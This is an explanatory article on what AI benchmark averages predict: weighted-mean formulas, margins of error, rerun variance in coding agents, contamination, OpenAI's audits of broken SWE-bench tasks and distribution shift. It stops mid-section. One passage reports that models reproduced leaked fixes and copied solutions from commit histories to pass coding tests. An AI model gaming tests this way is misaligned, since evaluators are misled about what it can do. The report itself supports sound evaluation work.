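# Estimating how an AI system will perform on new tasks from its average test score

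## What does an average test score estimate?

An average test score is an AI system's mean result on a set of test problems. A chatbot that answers 800 out of 1,000 exam questions correctly scores 80%. AI developers publish such scores when they release a model, mostly for benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. Readers use the score as a guide to how the system will do on new tasks, since few care about the test problems themselves. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is meant to predict performance, because anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will perform acceptably on future cases.

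How well an average score predicts performance on new tasks depends mainly on which tasks it includes and how each result was converted to a number. The average alone doesn't show either, but notation can make both explicit.

### The formula, term by term

A *system*, written π, is the AI model together with whatever accompanied it in the test: its prompt, its tools, the software around it. A *task*, μ, is a single problem for the system, such as one question or one bug to fix. The *task class*, M, is the set of all the tasks under consideration. The *task distribution*, p, gives each task in M its probability of coming up, and these probabilities add up to 1. The *performance measure*, R, is the rule that turns the system's result on a task into a number, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Aggregate performance* is then the expected result over the task distribution:

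Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over every task μ in M.

R(π, μ) is the score system π gets on one attempt at task μ. E stands for expected value, the mean score over many attempts at that same task. The formula uses the mean because the score can vary between attempts. The system may answer the same question differently, the task may involve chance, and the marking may be unreliable. Multiplying by p(μ) gives common tasks more weight than rare ones, and adding up the results over all tasks in M gives a single number.

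An average test score estimates Φ. Testers can't run every task in a large class, so they run a sample. If they pick tasks in proportion to p, the unweighted mean of the results approximates Φ, with a sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows.

José Hernández-Orallo presented the formula in this form in a summer school lecture in 2014. The written version, *AI Evaluation* (2016), carries a notice that a journal paper has largely superseded it. That paper is *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016), published in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, whose acknowledgements trace it to the same lecture. The formula is an ordinary weighted mean, which is much older, but this form is useful because it makes explicit that somebody has to choose p and R. Later authors use the same idea with different terms. Burden uses "task" for the whole class and "instance" for a single problem, which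 can confuse readers who compare the two accounts. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines the same expected score for a "battery" of tasks, with every result between 0 and 1 and a stated budget of computing time, calls or human help.

The source of p varies between tests. When a program generates the test problems at random, the program itself fixes both M and p, as Hernández-Orallo pointed out in the lecture. Burden allows p to follow the natural frequency of tasks or to deliberately emphasize the important ones. With a fixed list of questions, p is usually implicit, with every question counting equally even if nobody would ask it in practice. Sometimes p is accidental, as it was when machine-learning researchers tested new methods on ten or twenty datasets of their own choosing from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, which was long a common practice. The lecture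 slides describe the resulting p as "changing and arbitrary", and *AI Evaluation* adds that when researchers pick the problems on which to test their own method, the supposed average can end up closer to a best case.

The choice of p can determine which of two systems has the higher average. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, over all possible problems and under certain very even distributions, no method beats any other on average. Hernández-Orallo replies that real problems do not come from such distributions, since it is implausible that people meet a problem and its exact opposite equally often. Under a more realistic p, one system can have a higher Φ than another. But that advantage is relative to that p, so a published average cannot be fully interpreted without a description of its p.

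### A support assistant with a score of 80%

Take an invented example, an AI assistant that answers a company's customer-support requests. Each request is a task. R is 1 if the assistant resolves the request and 0 if it does not, so the expected result on any group of requests is simply the success rate. The requests fall into three kinds:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
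|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60% | 95% | 57 points |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 21 points |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| All | 100% | | 80 points |

The formula sums over individual requests, but grouping them changes nothing. Each kind contributes its share of the requests multiplied by the success rate within it:

Φ = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.57 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.80

The assistant's average score is 80%, but its success rate is not 80% on any of the three kinds of request. Out of every 100 requests, it succeeds on 80, of which 57 are simple. It fails on the other 20, of which 3 are simple, 9 are medium and 8 are hard. Hard requests therefore account for two fifths of the failures, though they make up only a tenth of the traffic.

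### Putting results on a common scale

Adding up results only makes sense if they are commensurate, meaning that a point on one task is worth a point on another. Hernández-Orallo gives the case of one problem with scores from 0 to 1 and another with scores from 0 to 10,000. Suppose both are equally likely and a system gets 1 on the small scale and 4,000 on the large one. Its average is 2,000.5. If it had failed the small-scale problem completely, its average would have been 2,000. The second problem has swallowed the first. (If both scores are in euros, this may be exactly what one wants.)

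*ALE-Bench* (2025) tests AI systems on optimisation problems from programming contests. Each problem has its own scoring rule, so *ALE-Bench* takes the system's rank among the contestants on each problem and converts it, by a method similar to chess Elo ratings, into a "performance" figure that is comparable across problems. It averages these figures instead of using the contest's own overall rating, because one exceptional result can inflate that rating. A drawback of the conversion is that the figures depend on who else entered the contest.

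Other scores can't simply be averaged, even though they all run from 0 to 1. Precision, for example, is the share of a system's alarms that are right. If 9 of a system's 10 alarms are right on one batch of images and 45 of its 90 are right on another, its precision is 90% on the first batch and 50% on the second. The mean of those figures is 70%, but only 54 of the 100 alarms are right. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) states the general rule that the arithmetic mean suits unconditional scores, while a conditional score such as precision needs an average that accounts for how often the condition (here, an alarm) occurs.

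Many machine-learning researchers concluded from problems like these that nobody should average scores across different datasets. Hernández-Orallo thought this went too far, because researchers can often normalise the scores or convert them to a common unit, such as the cost in euros of each false alarm and each miss. The problem doesn't arise for the support assistant, because every request has the same two possible results.

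### From the average to a forecast

Before anyone has read the assistant's next request, the chance that it is a particular request μ is p(μ), and the expected result on μ is E[R(π, μ)]. The expected result on the next request is therefore the sum of p(μ)E[R(π, μ)] over all possible requests, which is the definition of Φ. So the forecast for the next request is 80%, which is exact apart from the sampling error in estimating Φ.

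The argument assumes that the new request comes from the same distribution as the test tasks and that the test's values of R still apply. If the request comes from a different distribution q, the correct forecast is Σ q(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], which will generally differ from the original forecast. If the definition of success or the circumstances in which the assistant works have changed, the sum needs new values of R.

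Hernández-Orallo attached these two conditions to the forecast in June 2021, on a panel at the *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop* held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The slide by Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Metrics and Measurement Methods*, gives the goal as estimating the expected result of system π on a new task μ. The method is to choose a distribution p over a class of problems, such as the configurations of a navigation task, and a measure, such as navigation success, then calculate the aggregate performance and extrapolate. According to the slide, this is useful if μ comes from p and "the operating condition in R does not change", but "this is almost never the case".

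The slide does not define "operating condition". The term is best read broadly, as everything testers hold fixed while they measure performance, except the tasks themselves: how serious errors are, the standard of success, the tools, the resources and the users. If a company starts counting a request as resolved only when the customer agrees, it has changed the operating conditions, even if it keeps receiving the same requests.

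The phrase "almost never" comes from a slide that gives no data to support it. Read strictly, it is close to a truism, because no two months of customer requests have exactly the same distribution, and a small change in p usually changes the forecast only a little. As a claim about large changes, it needs an argument, which rests mostly on how general AI systems have become. The ADeLe Team, a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, grants that aggregate scores are useful for judging performance on a specific task. But it objects that they presuppose a match between test and deployment, which no longer holds for general-purpose AI because people use it for an ever-widening range of things. Burden makes a related point with the example of a request to solve an equation through poetry in Latin. Users can combine tasks at will, so nobody can test every combination or know in advance whether a new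 one will lead to an unsafe response. On this view, the conditions are reasonable for a machine that sorts parcels and much harder to meet for a chatbot, with the support assistant somewhere in between.

Even when both conditions hold, the 80% forecast applies only if all we know about a request is that it came from p. Once somebody reads the request and sees that it is hard, the right figure is 20%. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) complain that aggregate metrics lack this kind of detail about how a particular system will behave on a particular problem. To address this, Hernández-Orallo proposed at the NIST workshop comparing a profile of the system's capabilities with a profile of the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) has since developed this approach for language models.

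### Worst case, best case and who needs which

The mean is one way among several to summarise results. The 2014 lecture set two others beside it:

Φmin(π, M) = min E[R(π, μ)]

Φmax(π, M) = max E[R(π, μ)]

The minimum over all tasks in M is the worst-case performance and the maximum is the best-case performance. Across the three kinds of request, the assistant's worst case is 20% and its best case is 95%. Across individual requests, the worst case may well be 0, since there is probably some request that it never resolves. Neither formula contains p, so a change in how often different requests arrive doesn't change either figure, as long as no new request enters the class. The drawback is that a failure that occurs once in a million requests counts as much as one that occurs daily. The median and the lowest tenth of results are compromises between the extremes and the mean.

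The appropriate summary depends on who will use it. Developers often want to compare two versions of a system, and an average on the same test may be enough for that, because p and R are the same for both versions. The average does not show how good either version is. Burden notes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but that neither may be much good if the test problems were trivially easy.

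Buyers have the narrower question of whether a system can automate specific tasks within their own organisation (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025, *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*). An average score on other tasks answers this only if those tasks resemble the buyer's own. A firm considering the support assistant needs to know what share of its own requests are hard before the 80% is of much use.

Regulators look for assurance about safety, legal compliance and risks to society. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy against which they have tested the system "and which can be expected". They must also list any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. Providers must therefore give a forecast and at least some of the conditions it depends on, which is more than most developers provide with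 published benchmark scores.

A good average does little to reassure safety evaluators, who try to find out whether a system could do serious harm. Burden, Tešić and colleagues found in their survey that safety evaluations often look for the worst cases, for instance by having people try to provoke harmful behaviour. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* reports similar views about other fields from speakers at the 2021 workshop. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT observed that average performance is a poor guide in health care because the patients far from the average often belong to groups that medicine already serves badly. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto said that security needs a worst-case analysis.

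A worst case, however, is harder to establish than an average. A random sample of requests gives a fair estimate of the mean, but the lowest success rate among the tasks in a test is at least as high as the lowest in the whole class and may be much higher, because the task that causes a disaster may not be in the sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of current testing, because the possible uses of AI are so diverse that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail.

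## How accurate is the estimate when nothing changes?

Even if customers keep sending the same mix of requests and the company keeps judging the answers in the same way, the forecast of 80% for the support assistant can still be off, because the company tested it on a sample of requests. A different sample would have produced a slightly different score, and so would a second attempt at the same sample. These errors are random, and standard statistical methods can estimate their likely size. Bias is harder to deal with, because a bigger sample does not correct it. The score is biased if developers used the test questions to build or choose the system, or if the marking is faulty.

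### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two meanings evaluators may give to a system's accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is the success rate the system would have on one fixed set of test questions if it answered them many times. *Generalized accuracy* is the success rate it would have on the wider population of similar questions. When every result is 1 or 0 and the testers sample their questions from p, generalized accuracy equals Φ. Benchmark accuracy is the mean of E[R(π, μ)] over the n questions in the test.

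A forecast for new tasks needs generalized accuracy, since the new tasks are not in the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough only when the test questions themselves are what matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving knowledge test with published questions and a specific open problem in mathematics.

The wider population is sometimes real and sometimes imagined. The support company can draw 500 requests at random from its own records. People usually write or pick the questions for an exam-style benchmark, rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, acknowledges this and asks the reader to imagine a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population behind the test. The margins below are only as meaningful as the population they describe. For the support assistant, that population is next month's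 requests, but for many benchmarks it is a loosely defined set of similar questions.

### Two sources of random error

Write x(μ) for E[R(π, μ)], the system's success rate on question μ. The variance of a single result, meaning its average squared distance from Φ, splits into two parts:

between = Σ p(μ) · (x(μ) − Φ)²

within = Σ p(μ) · x(μ) · (1 − x(μ))

The between-question part, which Wang calls "data noise", measures how much the success rate varies across questions. It is zero if the success rate is the same on every question. The within-question part, which Wang calls "prediction noise", measures how inconsistent the system is on the same question. It is zero if, on each question, the system either always passes or always fails. When each result is 1 or 0, the two parts add up to Φ(1 − Φ).

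Now let the testers draw n questions independently, run each one K times and average all nK results. The variance of that average depends on what they want it to estimate:

Variance as an estimate of benchmark accuracy = within / (nK)

Variance as an estimate of generalized accuracy = between / n + within / (nK)

With benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only error comes from luck in the individual attempts, which averages out over all nK of them. Generalized accuracy has a second source of error, because the sample may contain too many or too few hard questions. This error depends only on the number of questions, so K does not appear in its term.

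The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. Miller suggests that developers publish the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

For the support assistant, assume that every request has exactly the success rate of its kind (95%, 70% or 20%). Then

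between = 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 0.0135 + 0.0030 + 0.0360 = 0.0525

within = 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0285 + 0.0630 + 0.0160 = 0.1075

With n = 500 requests, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

| Runs of each request | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 | ±3.5 |
| 10 | ±0.9 | ±2.2 |
| No limit | 0 | ±2.0 |

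A company that runs its 500 requests ten times each learns quite precisely how the assistant does on those 500 requests. Its forecast for new requests improves much less. The margin is ±2.2 points, and more reruns can't bring it below ±2.0. Running 5,000 different requests once each would take the same number of attempts and give a margin of ±1.1. About 1,270 different requests, run once each, would be enough for ±2.2.

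Reruns are still useful because new questions cost money to write and mark, while an extra run needs only computing time. Miller advises adding runs until the within-question variance divided by the number of runs per question is small compared with the between-question variance. In an example where success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four runs per question halve the variance of the average score compared with one run, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

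Assuming that every hard request has a 20% success rate may make reruns look more useful than they are. Perhaps the assistant always resolves one hard request in five and never resolves the other four. The average would be the same, and so would the single-run margin of ±3.5 points, since the total variance is still 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. But 0.016 of that variance would move from the within part to the between part, which reruns do not reduce. Running each question only once is not enough to tell which case holds.

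Testers can also make the mistake of treating all 5,000 results from ten runs as independent, which would give a margin of ±1.1 points instead of the correct ±2.2. Miller warns against this. *evalci* (2026) says that evaluators have had the statistical methods but lacked a convenient tool, and it describes a software library that handles such repeated answers correctly.

### Questions that come in groups

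The formulas also assume that questions are drawn independently, which isn't true of many benchmarks. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has several questions about each passage. MGSM contains school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. A system that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so another question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new one.

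The usual correction is the *clustered standard error*. It takes every pair of different questions i and j in the same group, multiplies the two deviations from the average score s̄, and adds the products to the squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The products roughly cancel if scores within a group are unrelated, while each group counts as a single observation if its scores always agree. Miller computed both versions of the standard error for Anthropic's models. On DROP it roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, which means the test's 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

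Similarly, if the support company's 500 test requests came from 100 incidents, with five requests of the same kind per incident, the single-run margin would be ±5.3 points instead of ±3.5.

Sometimes the groups matter only for certain forecasts. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, where a system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. All of the issues come from 12 Python repositories, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. It is fair to treat the sample size as 500 when forecasting performance on further issues from those 12 projects. But for a forecast about Python projects in general, the sample size is closer to 12, which is too small for even a clustered standard error to be trustworthy.

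### NIST's comparison of three methods

Keller and colleagues tried three ways of calculating a margin of error for a score, using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard has reasoning puzzles, and Global-MMLU Lite tests general knowledge in several languages.

The *simple average* takes the mean over the n questions and divides the standard deviation by √n. The *regression-free* method also works from averages, but it uses several runs per question and a standard error that suits the chosen target. The third method fits a *generalized linear mixed model*, an established technique in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, such a model sets

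log(x / (1 − x)) = a − d

where x is the chance that a system answers a question correctly, a is the system's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it estimates each ability as a fixed number but treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. Averaging x over that whole distribution gives generalized accuracy.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, says that the methods produced similar accuracy figures and differed mainly in their margins of error. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average made the margins much too wide because it included error from sampling questions, which does not arise when the questions are fixed. For the support assistant, this would mean reporting ±3.5 points instead of ±2.9. For generalized accuracy, the simple average was valid but imprecise. The regression-free method had narrower margins because of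 the extra runs, and the mixed model's were narrower still. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice between the two measures also affected rankings.

The mixed model's extra precision comes from extra assumptions. In the usual version, the difficulties follow a bell curve, and a harder question lowers every system's log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount. Answers must also be independent once ability and difficulty are known. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the conditions for a related split of the variance: repeated runs must be interchangeable, the effects must be additive except for interactions between pairs of them, and the random effects must be independent with a mean of zero. A question that only some systems saw in training would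 fit the simple model poorly, because it would be easy only for those systems.

NIST limits its claim to models that are "well specified" and notes that mixed models offer some ways to check the assumptions. A narrow margin on a real benchmark is little evidence of accuracy by itself, because nobody knows the true generalized accuracy. The study's simulations are therefore important, because the researchers knew the true value in them and the mixed model recovered it.

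Mixed models also estimate the variance between questions and the variance between runs separately. NIST compared AI models on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid, and they averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, the AI models were more consistent from run to run, but their success varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore be the better way to improve a forecast for the table problems, while reruns would help relatively more on the logic task.

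### How much do scores vary from run to run?

The within-question part can be large for *agents*, systems that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Most published agent scores come from a single run of each task, which can't show how much results vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each with two *scaffolds* (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two settings of *temperature* (which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in total.

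The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. The standard deviation between runs is a better guide to the error in a typical run, because the gap between extremes overstates it. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by 1.7 points on average, which is at least as large as many of the improvements that developers announce.

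The scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic. They varied because the hardware and software that run the model introduce tiny numerical differences. Bjarnason and colleagues traced how such a difference grows in two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code more widely. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

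Setting the temperature to zero also changes the system under test. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller had warned of this in general terms, and added that a lower temperature may turn variation between answers to the same question into larger differences between questions, which reruns cannot average away.

All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured applies to benchmark accuracy. A forecast for new tasks has a larger error. With the other scaffold, for example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the formulas above, and treating the tasks as independent, a single run gives a margin of about ±4.2 points for generalized accuracy. Unlimited reruns would reduce that margin to about ±2.9 points.

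An average also doesn't show how reliable the agent is on each task. In the same configuration, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks, but all five succeeded on only 15.5%. A user who can check the result and try again will therefore get many more tasks done than the 34.4% average, while one who needs the same task done correctly every time can use the agent for fewer. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although the testers reset the software to the same state each time.

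The three models solved between about a sixth and two thirds of the tasks, far fewer than the best systems of late 2026. Stronger systems' scores should vary somewhat less. If an agent has 90% accuracy on 500 tasks and its attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed about 1.3 points, because its result is uncertain on so few tasks.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often care more about whether a new version beats the old one than about a single score. If the two systems answer separate samples of questions, the variances of their scores add, so the margin of error on the difference is wider than on either score. If they answer the same questions, testers can subtract the results question by question. Much of the between-question variance then cancels, because most systems do badly on roughly the same questions.

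Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, assuming one run each and no pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that once the questions are paired, inconsistency between runs is usually the larger source of error. Repeated runs therefore help more when comparing two systems than when forecasting the performance of one.

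The number of runs needed depends on the size of the improvement. At the median variation in their study, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and 36 runs for a gain of 1 point. These figures are for the same 500 tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the number of questions also matters. In Miller's example, which uses plausible invented values and assumes no variation between runs, detecting a difference of 3 points requires 969 independent questions.

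### Leaked questions and repeated tuning

All of these formulas assume that the developers did not use the test questions to build or select the system. If they did, the questions no longer resemble a fresh draw from p, and the score will tend to overstate how well the system performs on new tasks.

The simplest cause of this is a leak, also known as *contamination*. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text and code, which may include a benchmark's questions and even its answers. The system then does better on those questions than on equally hard ones it has never seen. More runs make the inflated score more precise but don't correct it, and adding questions from the same leaked source doesn't correct it either.

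Tuning can inflate a score even without a leak. Suppose the support company builds 20 versions of its assistant, all with a true success rate of 80% and the same strengths and weaknesses. It runs each version once on the same 500 requests and keeps the best. The winner will score about 82.7% on average, by luck alone, because the company has picked the version with the most favourable errors. Rerunning the winner on the same requests would expose this inflation, but it would not expose inflation from adjusting the prompt to suit those 500 requests. That advantage is real on the old requests and disappears only on new ones.

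How much tuning inflates scores in practice has to be measured. When researchers built a new version of the image benchmark ImageNet, models scored lower on it, but the researchers attributed the drop mainly to harder images rather than to tuning. The usual precaution is to tune on one set of questions and keep another for a single final test. Public benchmarks make this difficult because anyone can run the final test as often as they like.

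### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

Leaks and faulty marking can combine, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, keeping 500 of 1,699 problems after three engineers had reviewed each one. Many developers adopted it, but OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

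The audit covered 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, checked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, typically because the original programmers had fixed several issues at once and the benchmark described only one.

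The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI judged them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A system that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. (OpenAI had chosen the problems because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% is no estimate for the other 362.)

Yet GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description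 for at least some problems.

This probe showed that leaks had occurred but did not measure how many points they had added. Of the two faults, overly strict tests lower a capable system's score, while leaked answers raise it. The faults also interact, because a test that demands an unstated detail favors systems that have seen the answer. A score in the high seventies could therefore come from a system that programs well and has seen few of the answers, or from a weaker one that has seen more.

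As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under a researcher's supervision confirmed that 200 of them were broken, and five engineers per task, working in parallel, confirmed 249. Since nobody examined the unflagged tasks as closely, the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

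Some faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that omitted a requirement. Others were misleading descriptions and tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. (Even a sound test can pass code that a project's maintainers would reject.) OpenAI's estimate also casts doubt on the 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound one would reach 70%, so at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those points may have come from lax tests and others from leaked or copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

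A standard error would not have revealed any of this, but some statistical methods can help find faulty questions. NIST suggests using the difficulty estimates from a mixed model to pick out questions to recheck. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of audits, checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. The second score seems the most useful of these for forecasting, because it gives some idea of how much the faults affect the score.

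### Withheld test data

Keeping the questions secret is a more direct remedy for leaks. On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Outside organisations contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them using the same measures and scoring. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

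The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from a single model, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). NIST aims to reach hundreds of tasks and promises to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores.

Keeping test questions secret helps more against leaks than against the other biases. A developer who can submit many versions can still keep the one with the best score, unless the testers limit submissions or change the questions. Secret questions can also be faulty, and outsiders are less likely to notice. OpenAI's engineers could find the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read them, so when test data is secret, whoever holds it has to do the auditing.

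A clean test also doesn't guarantee that its tasks represent anyone else's. NIST's *FAQs* tell readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, but add that some generalization may become possible once the programme has many more datasets.

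## What happens when the mix of tasks changes?

A larger or cleaner test makes a forecast more precise only for the distribution of tasks that the testers sampled. Suppose a new help page takes over most of the support assistant's simple requests, while the company wins larger customers who send more hard ones. The assistant is the same as before, and so is its success rate on each kind of request:

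| Kind of request | Success rate | Old share | Old contribution | New share | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 95% | 60% | 57 points | 20% | 19 points |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 21 points | 30% | 21 points |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 2 points | 50% | 10 points |
| All | | 100% | 80 points | 100% | 50 points |

The average success rate falls from 80% to 50%, so the original score is off by 30 points, far more than the ±3.5 points of error from testing only 500 requests. Anyone who watched only the average would probably conclude that the assistant had got worse. Even an upgrade that raised the three success rates to 97%, 75% and 30% would bring the average up to only 57%.

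A new mix can also reverse a ranking. A rival assistant might resolve 90% of simple requests, 70% of medium ones and 35% of hard ones. It would score 78.5% on the old mix, slightly below the company's assistant, and 56.5% on the new one, clearly above it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "measure mismatch" in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, meaning that the benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions differs from the mix in the use that people care about.

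### Three kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers usually describe a task by its input X and its correct answer Y. A distribution shift can then take three basic forms.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. The support company's new mix is an example, because a hard request has the same right answer as before.

In *label shift*, some correct answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose the assistant also uses customers' descriptions to decide whether a product is faulty, and recognises 60% of faulty products and 98% of sound ones. If a bad batch raises the share of faulty products from 5% to 20%, but customers describe faulty and sound products as they did before, the assistant's accuracy falls from about 96% to 90%.

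In *concept shift*, the correct answer to the same input changes. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the correct reply to a customer who asks for a refund on day 20 changes from yes to no, even if the message is identical. An assistant that learned the old policy will still say yes.

A task μ includes its correct answer, so all three shifts are changes from the tested distribution p to a new distribution q. With covariate shift and label shift, the tested tasks may all still occur, but in different proportions. Concept shift creates tasks that could not have appeared in the test, such as the day-20 request with "no" as its right answer. It is also harder to notice, because the incoming messages may look normal.

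### How far can the average move?

The *total variation distance* between p and q is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(μ) − q(μ)|

For the support assistant it is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, because 40 out of every 100 requests have moved from simple to hard. If every result lies between 0 and 1, and the expected result on each task stays the same, then

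|Φ(π, M, q) − Φ(π, M, p)| ≤ TV(p, q)

In the worst case, probability shifts only from tasks the system always completes to tasks it always fails, and the average score falls by the amount of probability that shifted. The assistant's average falls by less, because 40% of its requests shift from tasks with a 95% success rate to tasks with a 20% success rate. The drop is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

If the company knew only its old score and the size of the shift, it could conclude only that the new average lies between 40% and 100%, a range too wide to be much help. With a shift of 0.05, the range would be 75% to 85%. The bound is therefore useful mostly for showing that a small shift can't change the average much.

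The distance between the old and new distributions also depends on how finely the tasks are described. Customers rarely send exactly the same message twice, so if each distinct message counts as its own task, the two distributions may hardly overlap. The distance is then close to 1 and the bound is useless. Grouping requests into kinds reduces the distance to 0.4, but the bound then holds only if the success rate within each kind stays the same.

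Sun and colleagues use a different distance. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculate the *Wasserstein distance* W₁, the average distance that probability must move along the scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the target mix. If the performance gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target mix by at most L · W₁. A thousand new questions that are all slightly harder than the old ones therefore count as a small shift, even though none of them was in the test. Using this bound requires estimates of the difficulties and L.

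Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks from many models' results and compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty. For 10 of the 25, the distance from an even spread was at least a tenth of the scale. An even spread isn't necessarily the right target, but the result shows that benchmarks can differ a lot in their mix of difficulties.

### Importance weighting

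If the company knows the new mix, it can often correct the old score without running the assistant again. *Importance weighting* counts each test result more or less heavily, so that the test resembles the new distribution. It rests on a small piece of algebra:

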